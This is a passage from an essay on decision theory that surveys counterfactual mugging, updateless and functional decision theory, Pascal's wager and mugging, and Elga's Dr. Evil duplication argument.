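If the simulation is perfect, taking both boxes isn't even ratifiable. A chooser who expects to take both should expect the real box to be empty, so if she sees a full one, she must be the simulation, in which case taking only one box would cause the real box to be full. EDT also recommends taking one box, because that is evidence that the real person gets $1,000,000, while taking both is evidence that the real person gets $1,000. These conclusions depend on the earlier premises that the simulation is conscious and cares about the real person's money. If the predictor used statistics instead of a simulation, CDT and EDT would still recommend taking both boxes.

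### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who pays receives nothing, unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued. Omega, a predictor she knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

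CDT and EDT both recommend keeping it. The coin has landed, and paying neither causes nor indicates any gain. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth:

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

If Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy when Omega is imperfect, as long as its accuracy is above 0.505 and is the same for people who would pay and people who would refuse.

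Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for her to pay. She will never meet Omega again, and she couldn't have signed a contract in advance because she didn't learn about the game until after the toss. He also stipulated that the coin was deterministic, so that she can't justify paying on the grounds that other versions of her, in other branches of a quantum universe, collect the $10,000.

One of Nesov's readers tried to make the case more familiar. Only two $100 lottery tickets are left, one of which will win $10,000, and your neighbour buys one for you while you are out. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. Some readers said they would pay him. Others noted that a neighbour's friendship is worth keeping and that he might do you a similar favour again, and neither is true of Omega.

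Another reader invented "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a person meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Nesov replied that the commitment applies only to the situation he described, in which Omega has appeared.

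This reply is reasonable, but it means she should use one thing she has learned, that Omega exists, and set aside another, that the coin landed tails. If she set aside both, she would have to weigh every predictor she might have met, and if she used both, she would keep her $100. The case for paying therefore depends on which state of knowledge she plans from, and she may never have been in that state.

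### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposes a general rule that would lead her to pay. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S, an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and an output Y to choose. He represents the physical world as a program that runs S in one or more places. The algorithm finds every place where a possible world runs S on input X, works out what would happen if S gave each output in all of those places, and chooses the output with the best overall result.

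The algorithm uses its input to identify which choice it is making, but not to change the weights it gives to the possible worlds. This is why the approach became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In counterfactual mugging, the algorithm runs in the tails world when Omega asks for money, and in the heads world when Omega makes its forecast. The output "pay" loses $100 in the tails world and gains $10,000 in the heads world, and both worlds keep their original weight of 1/2.

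UDT lets people use what they learn, because a policy can assign different choices to different information. Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on UDT, made this point in reply to an example from the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both avocado and hummus and found that she prefers hummus. If she maximised expected utility by her old beliefs, it seems she would have to choose avocado. Demski replied that even by those beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "eat avocado whatever happens". Following the better policy gives the same result as ordinary updating. UDT and ordinary updating give different results when a predictor's response depends on what she would do with information she might never receive.

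Dai later improved the theory, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out both versions formally. In the first, a reasoner chooses an output for the input it has received, while in the second, UDT1.1, it chooses a whole policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. This matters when, for example, two copies of a reasoner sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and win a prize only if one presses a red button and the other a blue one. A reasoner who considers only what to do in room 1 has no reason to prefer either colour, but one who chooses a whole policy can choose "red in room 1, blue in room 2", which always wins.

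### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares intended functional decision theory (FDT) to cover the same kinds of cases. Under FDT, the chooser asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best result, counting everything that depends on that output.

They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one here would not change the colour of the other. Causal dependence is a special case. Someone who copies down the first calculator's answer, for instance, would have written something else if the answer had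 been different.

A predictor can use a mental model, notes or a simulation instead of running the chooser's exact procedure, as long as its model gives the same answer as her procedure. Mistakes in the model weaken the prediction's dependence on her procedure without removing it.

The three theories can be written in the same form. Each one selects the act a that maximises the expected value V of the outcome, given an observation x:

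EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the chooser's probabilities and G is her map of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and changes only what depends on it according to G. In CDT that variable is her physical act, while in FDT it is the output of her decision procedure on inputs P, G and x. FDT's G includes logical as well as causal dependence.

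In EDT and CDT, the agent updates on the observation x, so if she sees a full box, it is full in every option she considers. In FDT, x only identifies which output she is choosing. When she sees the million and considers taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. She therefore takes one box, and she also pays the driver. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, because the lesion doesn't model her procedure and so doesn't depend on its output. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, although they present the simpler one.

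### Whether the dependence is well defined

FDT requires a map of dependencies, and nobody has shown how to draw that map in general. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing it had been different is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

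The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the problem is more serious. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical claim. If FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply both that the other box is empty and that it holds a million. He asks why the chooser doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes two boxes, which is false but possible. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) tries to avoid the difficulty in another way, by defining FDT as a search over programs in a computable model of the environment.

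MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. Whether a predictor models the chooser's procedure could then depend on how someone interprets the predictor's outputs.

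He also points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Such a predictor doesn't seem to model anyone's procedure, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this. FDT would then recommend two boxes for a statistical predictor and one for a simulating predictor, which is close to Neal's position, but it would lose much of its original appeal.

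### A bomb in the box

In his strongest objection, MacAskill grants that the predictor simulated the chooser. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note explaining all this.

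CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill says FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, even though it contains a bomb. A person whose policy is to take that box even when she sees a bomb in it will almost certainly find no bomb and save $100, with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of dying. Judged in advance, this is the better policy unless she values avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶. But if she has already seen a bomb and follows the policy, the predictor has made an extremely rare mistake and she dies without gaining anything.

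Under a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy it. The principle also rules out paying the driver and leaving the visible $1,000 behind, so anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay rejects it. In the bomb case, rejecting it can lead someone to choose certain death.

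Demski replied that taking the left-hand box is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill implies that other outcomes were possible by giving a failure rate, and Demski thinks a decision problem should come with a clear account of how people end up in it. The right test of a policy is then how well it does across that whole process. This gives UDT a definite standard of success, but MacAskill doesn't find the standard compelling, and it is hard to see why a woman looking at a bomb should care about it.

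Another reply distinguished two cases by what the simulation saw. If the predictor showed it a left-hand box without a bomb, the forecast didn't depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb, and UDT agrees that she should pay the $100. If the simulation did see a bomb, she might be the simulation. A person who cares only about herself should still pay, because taking the left-hand box would kill her if she is real, and her choice doesn't matter to her if she is simulated. The commenter who made this point conceded that UDT can't represent such selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

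If she does care about the real person, both choices can be ratifiable under CDT. If she expects to take the right-hand box, she thinks it quite likely that she is real, and she won't risk the bomb to save $100. If she expects to take the left-hand box, she is almost certain that she is the simulation, because the real person would then hardly ever see a bomb, and so taking it seems safe. The possibility of being simulated therefore doesn't settle what she should do, although it does with the transparent boxes.

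### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that people who follow it get more of what they want, which is a version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people are compared. Although one-boxers do better among everyone who might face the predictor, two-boxers do better among people already looking at a full box.

Blackmail shows the same split. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose disclosure would cost the victim $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of those who would refuse. Those who would refuse therefore lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while those who would pay are always threatened and lose $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the threat has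 arrived. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would recommend paying.

Schwarz considers a blackmail victim who could avoid ruin with a single payment of $1, and calls it insane to refuse. She is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what a person does in the dilemma and not on which theory she used to decide. They acknowledge having no formal definition of fairness. A causalist can object that the contents of the box also affect the outcome and are outside the chooser's control.

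Schwarz also offers a case without a predictor. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he has children and is miserable. One reader objected that the story requires an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz answered that he had only assumed the father's choice was probably the same. The example is damaging to FDT because the son accepts misery to secure an existence he already has, and nobody was rewarding his policy.

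### What commitment and reputation explain

Existing decision theories can often justify paying. Suppose that before the predictor makes its forecast about the transparent boxes, the chooser can deposit $1,001 with someone who will return it only if she takes one box. If both boxes are full, she would then end up with $999,999 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking one. CDT also recommends making the deposit, if the predictor will take it into account.

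Reputation works in a similar way. A hitchhiker who expects to need other drivers, and knows they will hear what she did, has an ordinary causal reason to pay. A blackmail victim who wants to discourage the next blackmailer has the same kind of reason to refuse. Schwarz adds that an agent's values can have the same effect. Someone who follows CDT but is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer. To build a successful agent, Schwarz would give it concern for others instead of FDT.

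MacAskill would evaluate acts and dispositions separately, as a causalist could with Professor Causey's outlets. The hitchhiker's best disposition is then to pay, even though paying is the wrong act once she is safely in the city. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, by contrast, keeps the recommendations of UDT and FDT but explains them as cooperation with one's past self. On that view, the woman facing the bomb can understand what would be best for her now and still choose to honour a plan.

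UDT and FDT are needed only for the remaining cases, where a selfish person could not commit herself beforehand, nobody will learn what she does, and she already knows how the prediction turned out. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should act as she would have committed to act, because it is odd for a theory to recommend binding oneself against its own later advice. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study this kind of stability formally and sketch conditions under which agents using versions of UDT would keep their properties over time. But a stable theory can still give bad advice, so someone can refuse to take the bomb while accepting that a perfectly consistent planner would take it.

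### When no predictor responded

Even if UDT or FDT is right, the policy helps only if a predictor responded to it or would have responded to it. The predictor doesn't have to be present. The one that left the bomb is long dead, and Omega would have paid only if the coin had landed heads. But if the driver rescues everyone he meets, a hitchhiker who pays him ends up with $999,000 instead of $1,000,000. If someone fills the second transparent box at random, a person who takes only that box loses $1,000 every time. And if someone placed the bomb by tossing a coin, a person who always takes the left-hand box would die half the time.

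Under Nesov's post, a commenter claimed to be Omega and said he had just tossed a coin and needed $100 from every reader. Another reader answered, "I don't believe you." The chooser in Nesov's problem can't say this, because Nesov stipulated that Omega is honest. Anyone else would need evidence that the $10,000 was ever on offer, and a coin landing tails provides none. Records of payments to other people would help, but only if they showed that Omega paid the winners who would have handed over $100 if the coin had gone against them, and didn't pay the others. A list of winners wouldn't show this directly, because none of them was asked to pay.

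## Acting on an observer who may not exist

A reasoner doesn't have to be sure that an observer exists before she has a reason to act for it. The bus passenger doesn't know whether inspectors will board, but she may still do well to buy a ticket. Let q be her credence that there is an observer who will respond to her act in the way she expects. If acting for the observer gains her B when it exists and loses her C when it doesn't, acting is better when:

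q × B > (1 − q) × C

q > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even credence, at which acting for the observer and ignoring it have equal expected value.

Suppose a ticket costs 4 francs, the fine is 100, and a passenger who pays the fine doesn't also have to buy a ticket. If inspectors board, having a ticket saves her 96 francs, so B is 96. If they don't, she has spent 4 francs for nothing, so C is 4. The break-even credence is 4 / (96 + 4), or 4%. If inspectors check one ride in twenty, her credence should be 5% and she should buy the ticket, because riding without one would cost her 5 francs on average, a franc more than the fare. If they checked only one ride in thirty, riding without a ticket would cost her about 3.33 francs on average, and a passenger who cared only about money would not buy one.

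The threshold of 1/1001 for a simulating predictor comes from the same formula, with B = $1,000,000 and C = $1,000. But B depends on the decision theory as well as the prizes. Under CDT, one-boxing gains nothing if a statistical predictor has already filled the boxes, so no credence in that predictor is high enough to justify it. C can also be far larger than a bus fare, for example when someone mistakes a real emergency for a test.

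### Where the credence should come from

The passenger can start with a base rate, which is how often situations like hers contain an observer. On a quiet rural line, she might know that inspectors check one ride in a hundred. She can then adjust this 1% for any cues she notices, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | observer) / P(cue | no observer)

Suppose a passenger sees two people get on at different doors, stay standing although there are free seats, and look along the rows. She thinks this behavior is ten times more likely if they are plainclothes inspectors than if they are not. Her odds that they are inspectors rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a credence of 10/109, or about 9%. At 1% she would have done better without a ticket, but at 9% she should buy one, even though very probably nobody will check.

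Not seeing a cue is also evidence. If she would see such a pair on half of the rides with inspectors and on 5% of the others, not seeing one should lower her credence that inspectors are aboard from 1% to about 0.5%.

She could make a mistake at either step. She might use the wrong reference class, which is the set of situations she treats as similar to her own. The national inspection rate comes mostly from busier lines, so it may be a poor guide to the last bus up a valley. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) warns of a reference class that no evidence can get a person out of. Someone who counts herself among the deluded people who think they are important can dismiss any evidence that she is important, since deluded people also believe they have evidence. In the same way, a passenger who counts herself among people who imagine inspectors could ignore an inspector's badge.

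Cues are only useful if they are more common when there is an observer. A man's glance is almost no evidence that he is watching her, because passengers glance at each other on every bus. The ratio in the formula is close to 1, even though an observer would also glance at her. Cues can also share a cause. If the two people are standing and looking around because they have lost a child's glove, she shouldn't multiply her odds by ten for the standing and by ten again for the looking.

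A third mistake is to treat a possible observer as a probable one. An inspector is either on the bus or not, but that doesn't make the chance 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* makes this point with a lottery ticket, which either wins or doesn't but has only a one in a million chance of winning. The more detail we add to our description of the inspector, the less likely the description is to be true.

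### Pascal's wager

As B gets larger, the break-even credence approaches zero. If acting costs 4 francs and an observer would pay 4 billion for it, a credence of one in a billion is enough to break even, and nobody has a base rate for such observers.

The mathematician Blaise Pascal made an extreme version of this argument in the seventeenth century, in notes for his *Pensées*. God is the grader, rewarding people for how they have chosen. The first two of Pascal's several arguments fit the break-even formula. In the first, Pascal claims that someone who wagers on God and is wrong loses nothing, so C is zero and any credence above zero is enough. In the second, an imagined opponent objects that he may be wagering too much, so Pascal supposes that the stake is one life and that God is as likely to exist as not. With two lives to win, the net gain is one life and the break-even credence is 1/2,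 so either choice is reasonable. With three to win, the break-even credence falls to 1/3 and the opponent ought to wager.

The third argument is the one that philosophers usually call Pascal's wager. It has three premises:

1. The payoffs are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite.
2. Rationality requires a probability above zero that God exists (and one that isn't infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every positive real number).
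3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, if there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected utilities are:

Wager for God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

Wager against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

The value of p no longer matters as long as it is positive, so Pascal can drop the assumption that it is 1/2.

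Philosophers have attacked all three premises. The first is in tension with the third, because infinite utilities break one of the usual axioms behind expected utility theory. That axiom requires someone who prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, to be indifferent between the dollar and some sufficiently small chance of salvation. If salvation is infinitely good, no such chance exists, because she would give up the dollar for any chance at all. An atheist who thinks the idea of God is contradictory can reject the second premise by assigning God's existence a probability of zero, and someone with no evidence either way might not have a probability to assign. The third premise relies on expected value, which is a doubtful guide to a gamble that a person takes only once and whose outcomes are so far apart.

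### Many gods

Pascal's table has a column for only one God. Diderot replied that "An Imam could reason just as well this way", and James Cargile showed how easy it is to add more columns. For every real number, he said, there is a possible God who likes contemplating that number above all else. If each of them gives an infinite reward to his own believers only, then by the wager's reasoning we should believe in all of them, which nobody can do. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection is decisive.

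George Schlesinger answered that when several options have infinite expected utility, a person should choose the one most likely to bring the reward. Defenders of the wager then need a reason to think Pascal's God is more likely than the rest. Jeff Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, because perfection implies all his other traits. James Franklin says Pascal was writing for Parisians around 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously, but Paul Saka replies that they knew about Islam, Judaism and several kinds of Protestantism.

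These replies can reduce the number of gods to consider, but they also give up much of what made the wager attractive. Pascal began by saying that reason could not decide whether God exists. If probabilities have to break the ties, a person needs evidence or arguments about which God is most likely, and the size of the reward is no longer enough to decide the wager.

### Tossing a coin for God

Alan Hájek, who wrote the Encyclopedia's article, accepts all three premises for the sake of argument and denies that the conclusion follows. (R. A. Duff had made the same objection earlier.) Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this mixed strategy is:

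½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞

That is no worse than wagering for God outright. She could also wager for God only if her lottery ticket wins. She could even forget about God and go out for a hamburger, since there is some chance that she will end up wagering for God anyway. Every option has infinite expected utility, so the rule in the third premise doesn't favour any of them.

Bradley Monton replies that a person whose coin lands tails is back where she started and has the same reason to toss it again. If she keeps tossing, she will eventually get heads. Robertson points out that success isn't guaranteed if her chance of wagering for God falls quickly enough from one try to the next. For example, if she uses a 4-sided die first, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, her chance of ever wagering for God is only 1/2. Monton and Kenny Easwaran answer that an idealised person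 could roll uncountably many times, and would then be certain to succeed. A real person can roll only finitely many times, so it isn't obvious why she should follow the idealised person's example.

Schlesinger's tie-breaker also works here, because wagering outright gives the best chance of salvation. Another reply is to make the reward enormous but finite, so that half of it is less than the whole and the coin toss is worse. But a finite reward fits badly with Pascal's own view that adding one to infinity adds nothing, and a person with a small enough credence can then refuse the wager.

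### Observers who reward opposite acts

Some possible gods don't just have different favourites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes the people who wager for him and rewards the people who don't. The break-even formula needs another term for an observer like this. Let q₁ be the credence in an observer who makes acting better by B₁, and q₂ the credence in one who makes refraining better by B₂. If at most one of them exists, the expected advantage of acting is:

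q₁ × B₁ − q₂ × B₂ − (1 − q₁ − q₂) × C

If the first two terms are equal, they cancel, and all that remains is the cost of acting for nobody.

With large stakes, though, the two credences have to be very nearly equal for the terms to cancel. Suppose both rewards are worth a trillion francs, both credences are about one in a million, and acting costs 4 francs. Acting is then better if q₁ is larger than q₂ by more than four parts in a million. Almost any evidence about the two observers could make that much difference. If the rewards are infinite, the terms don't cancel, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

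### Pascal's mugging

Finite rewards can cause much the same trouble as infinite ones. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside the simulated world to kill an unimaginable number of people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring all threats, possibly including threats to make copies of the victim, would work against this stranger. That policy wouldn't help against a stranger who offers a reward instead.

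*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents that version as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life.

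Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange. Pascal therefore expects to gain about 100 days by giving up one. He would break even at a credence of about 10⁻¹⁸, and he hands over the wallet because his is a hundred times higher.

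Pascal could have kept lowering his credence as the offers grew, but it is hard to find a principled reason for it to fall fast enough. A common rule favors simpler hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. But a short description can pick out a gigantic number. Yudkowsky's example is 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents made of threes, over seven trillion layers high. A hypothesis involving this number is only slightly more complex than one involving a thousand, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Expected utilities then may not add up to any definite total. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this problem, since he would be willing to give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸.

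### Whether other muggers cancel the offer

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) adapts the many-gods objection. Someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but Pascal has no reason to think it outweighs all the remote possibilities that favor keeping the wallet.

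A reader of Yudkowsky's original post argued similarly that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all he knew, cause a near-infinity of deaths in some outer world, and he typed it anyway. Another reader replied that the mugger's case is different because the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky agrees that the possibilities won't balance exactly unless something in the mathematics requires it.

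Hiller and Hasan question whether the mugger's word counts in his favour. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that he doesn't have them. This gives Pascal good reason to trust him less, but it doesn't prove that the reasons for and against handing over the wallet are equally strong. Pascal may be unable to tell which are stronger, and with stakes this large, his choice depends on a difference too small for him to estimate.

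### Limiting utility

One response to the mugger is to put an upper limit on utility. If nothing can be worth more than a million times what is in Pascal's wallet, Pascal can refuse any offer when his credence that the mugger will keep his promise is below about one in a million.

The drawback of limiting value is that very large goods have to count for less and less. Bostrom's Pascal would have to give up his view that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. Suppose the limit is 1,000,000 and a billion happy days are worth 999,999. Pascal would then refuse to trade a billion happy days for a gamble that had a two in a million chance of leaving him with nothing and otherwise gave him a trillion times as many. The limit seems even stranger for other people's lives. Saving another billion people could be worth almost nothing because so many others were already safe, though it would matter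 just as much to the people saved.

The limit also has to be low enough. If it were 10²⁰, the mugger's offer could be worth close to 10¹⁸, and Pascal would still pay.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Pascal could instead treat every probability below some level, such as 10⁻¹⁵, as zero. He would then ignore the mugger's offer and could still think that twice as many days are twice as good.

Hiller and Hasan's mugger objects to ignoring very small probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he will knock Pascal out during the next second. If that second is divided into a quadrillion equal parts, the chance that the blow lands in any particular part is about 10⁻¹⁶. If Pascal ignores each of these possibilities, he ignores a serious risk. He could add their probabilities together first, but then he needs a rule for which possibilities to group, and a different grouping could give a different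 decision.

Ignoring small probabilities would also excuse people from small contributions to large harms, such as the emissions from one unnecessary drive. Hiller and Hasan therefore allow Pascal to disregard a remote possibility only when an opposite possibility matches it, so he still has to decide whether the two match. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers how much it would help Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility when he plans for future muggings.

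### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credence to fall as fast as the stakes rise, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If X people exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all X, so a person who knows nothing else about herself should put her chance of being in that position at roughly 1/X. When she multiplies this chance by X lives, X cancels out, and the value of the mugger's offer depends on the evidence he gives her. Evidence that is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is not would make his offer worth about a billion lives, however many he says he will save.

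The penalty allows for people having a lot of influence. Yudkowsky supposes that 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life depend on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸, but ordinary experience of living on Earth is easily enough evidence to overcome that low prior.

For much larger numbers, no experience would be enough. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) and tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. His listener still refuses to believe she could save so many. Later, a colleague shows her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. She has to reject them too, because they imply that people on Earth could affect a googolplex of descendants. She could avoid some of this by letting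 the hole in the sky raise the value of the offer, as the calculation above allows. But she would then hand over five dollars while remaining almost certain it would do no good, which Yudkowsky finds unsatisfactory.

Hanson's argument also counts people, whereas Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. To cover that case, the penalty would have to count days of life, only one of which is the day Pascal meets the mugger. The penalty alone also doesn't keep the total expected utility finite. If every possible promise were worth about one life, infinitely many promises would still have an infinite total, so Yudkowsky combines this penalty with the one for complexity.

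*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the broader strategy of being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that even with a prior that penalises large payoffs, some long shots could be worth taking. Yudkowsky would keep his five dollars until he saw real evidence. If the sky did open, he would conclude that his tiny prior had been a mistake rather than simply multiply it by the strength of the evidence. He admits that this is logically incoherent, since he can already imagine the sky opening and work out what he would believe, but thinks it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. Similarly, a passenger who was sure that inspectors never used her line would decide that she had been wrong if an inspector asked for her ticket.

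## Observers who could create copies of you

The bus passenger took the number of inspectors as given and asked how likely it was that one was aboard. Some observers could change the odds by creating copies of a reasoner and rewarding or punishing them. The reasoner then has to ask whether she is one of the copies, which may seem more likely the more copies there are.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

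In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never misleads anyone. The PDF has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so both are now reading the message. The PDF will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

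The PDF is a grader that can reach Dup but not Dr. Evil. Elga argues that Dr. Evil still can't be sure the threat doesn't apply to him. His main evidence that he is Dr. Evil is his memories, such as those of growing up as a young evil mastermind, but Dup has the same memories and is wrong about who he is.

Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of a car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but this is no evidence that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

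Dr. Evil can trust his memories about what happened to Dr. Evil while doubting that it happened to him. Similarly, someone who had just received a transplant of another person's childhood memories might remember holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She could be confident that somebody once held the bear and equally confident that it wasn't her.

Elga proposes a principle called Indifference, under which similar predicaments deserve equal credence. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them couldn't tell them apart from the inside. Under this principle, Dr. Evil should have a credence of 1/2 that he is Dup.

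Indifference applies only to copies that exist in the same world as the person. Without this condition, she would have to give as much credence to a world in which she was a brain in a vat as to the world she thinks she lives in, which Elga calls absurd. Elga illustrates the same-world case with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of the brains are in the same subjective state as he is, then under Indifference he should be confident that he is one of them.

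### The argument for equal credence

Elga's argument for the principle is about a man called Al. While Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the researchers would have duplicated him either way.
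3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

By the second claim, "heads and Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails and Al". By the third, it is also one ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 0.9, each is 0.45. The rest follows:

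| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| He is the duplicate | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, as Indifference requires.

Elga defends the third claim, which is the controversial one, with a version in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes up knows what the third claim supposes he has learned. Elga says that Al went to sleep with a credence of 10% in heads and has since learned nothing relevant to the coin, so his credence should stay the same. If Al trusted his memories instead, he would be relieved to have avoided the coma. But the duplicate would feel the same relief, and the duplicate is the one who wakes up nine times out of ten.

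Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this is circular. Al has lost some information, because he used to be sure that he was Al. He has also learned that his identity now depends on how the coin landed. Let p be his credence that he is Al before he takes into account that only one of them woke up. Bayes' rule then gives his new credence in heads:

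0.1 × p / (0.1 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p))

If p is 0.9, this is 0.5. It is 0.1 only if p is 1/2, so Al's credence in heads stays the same only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either person. Elga replied by email that he could treat the third claim as a premise that is credible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues don't find it credible unless one already accepts Indifference. They still think equal credences are reasonable when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans.

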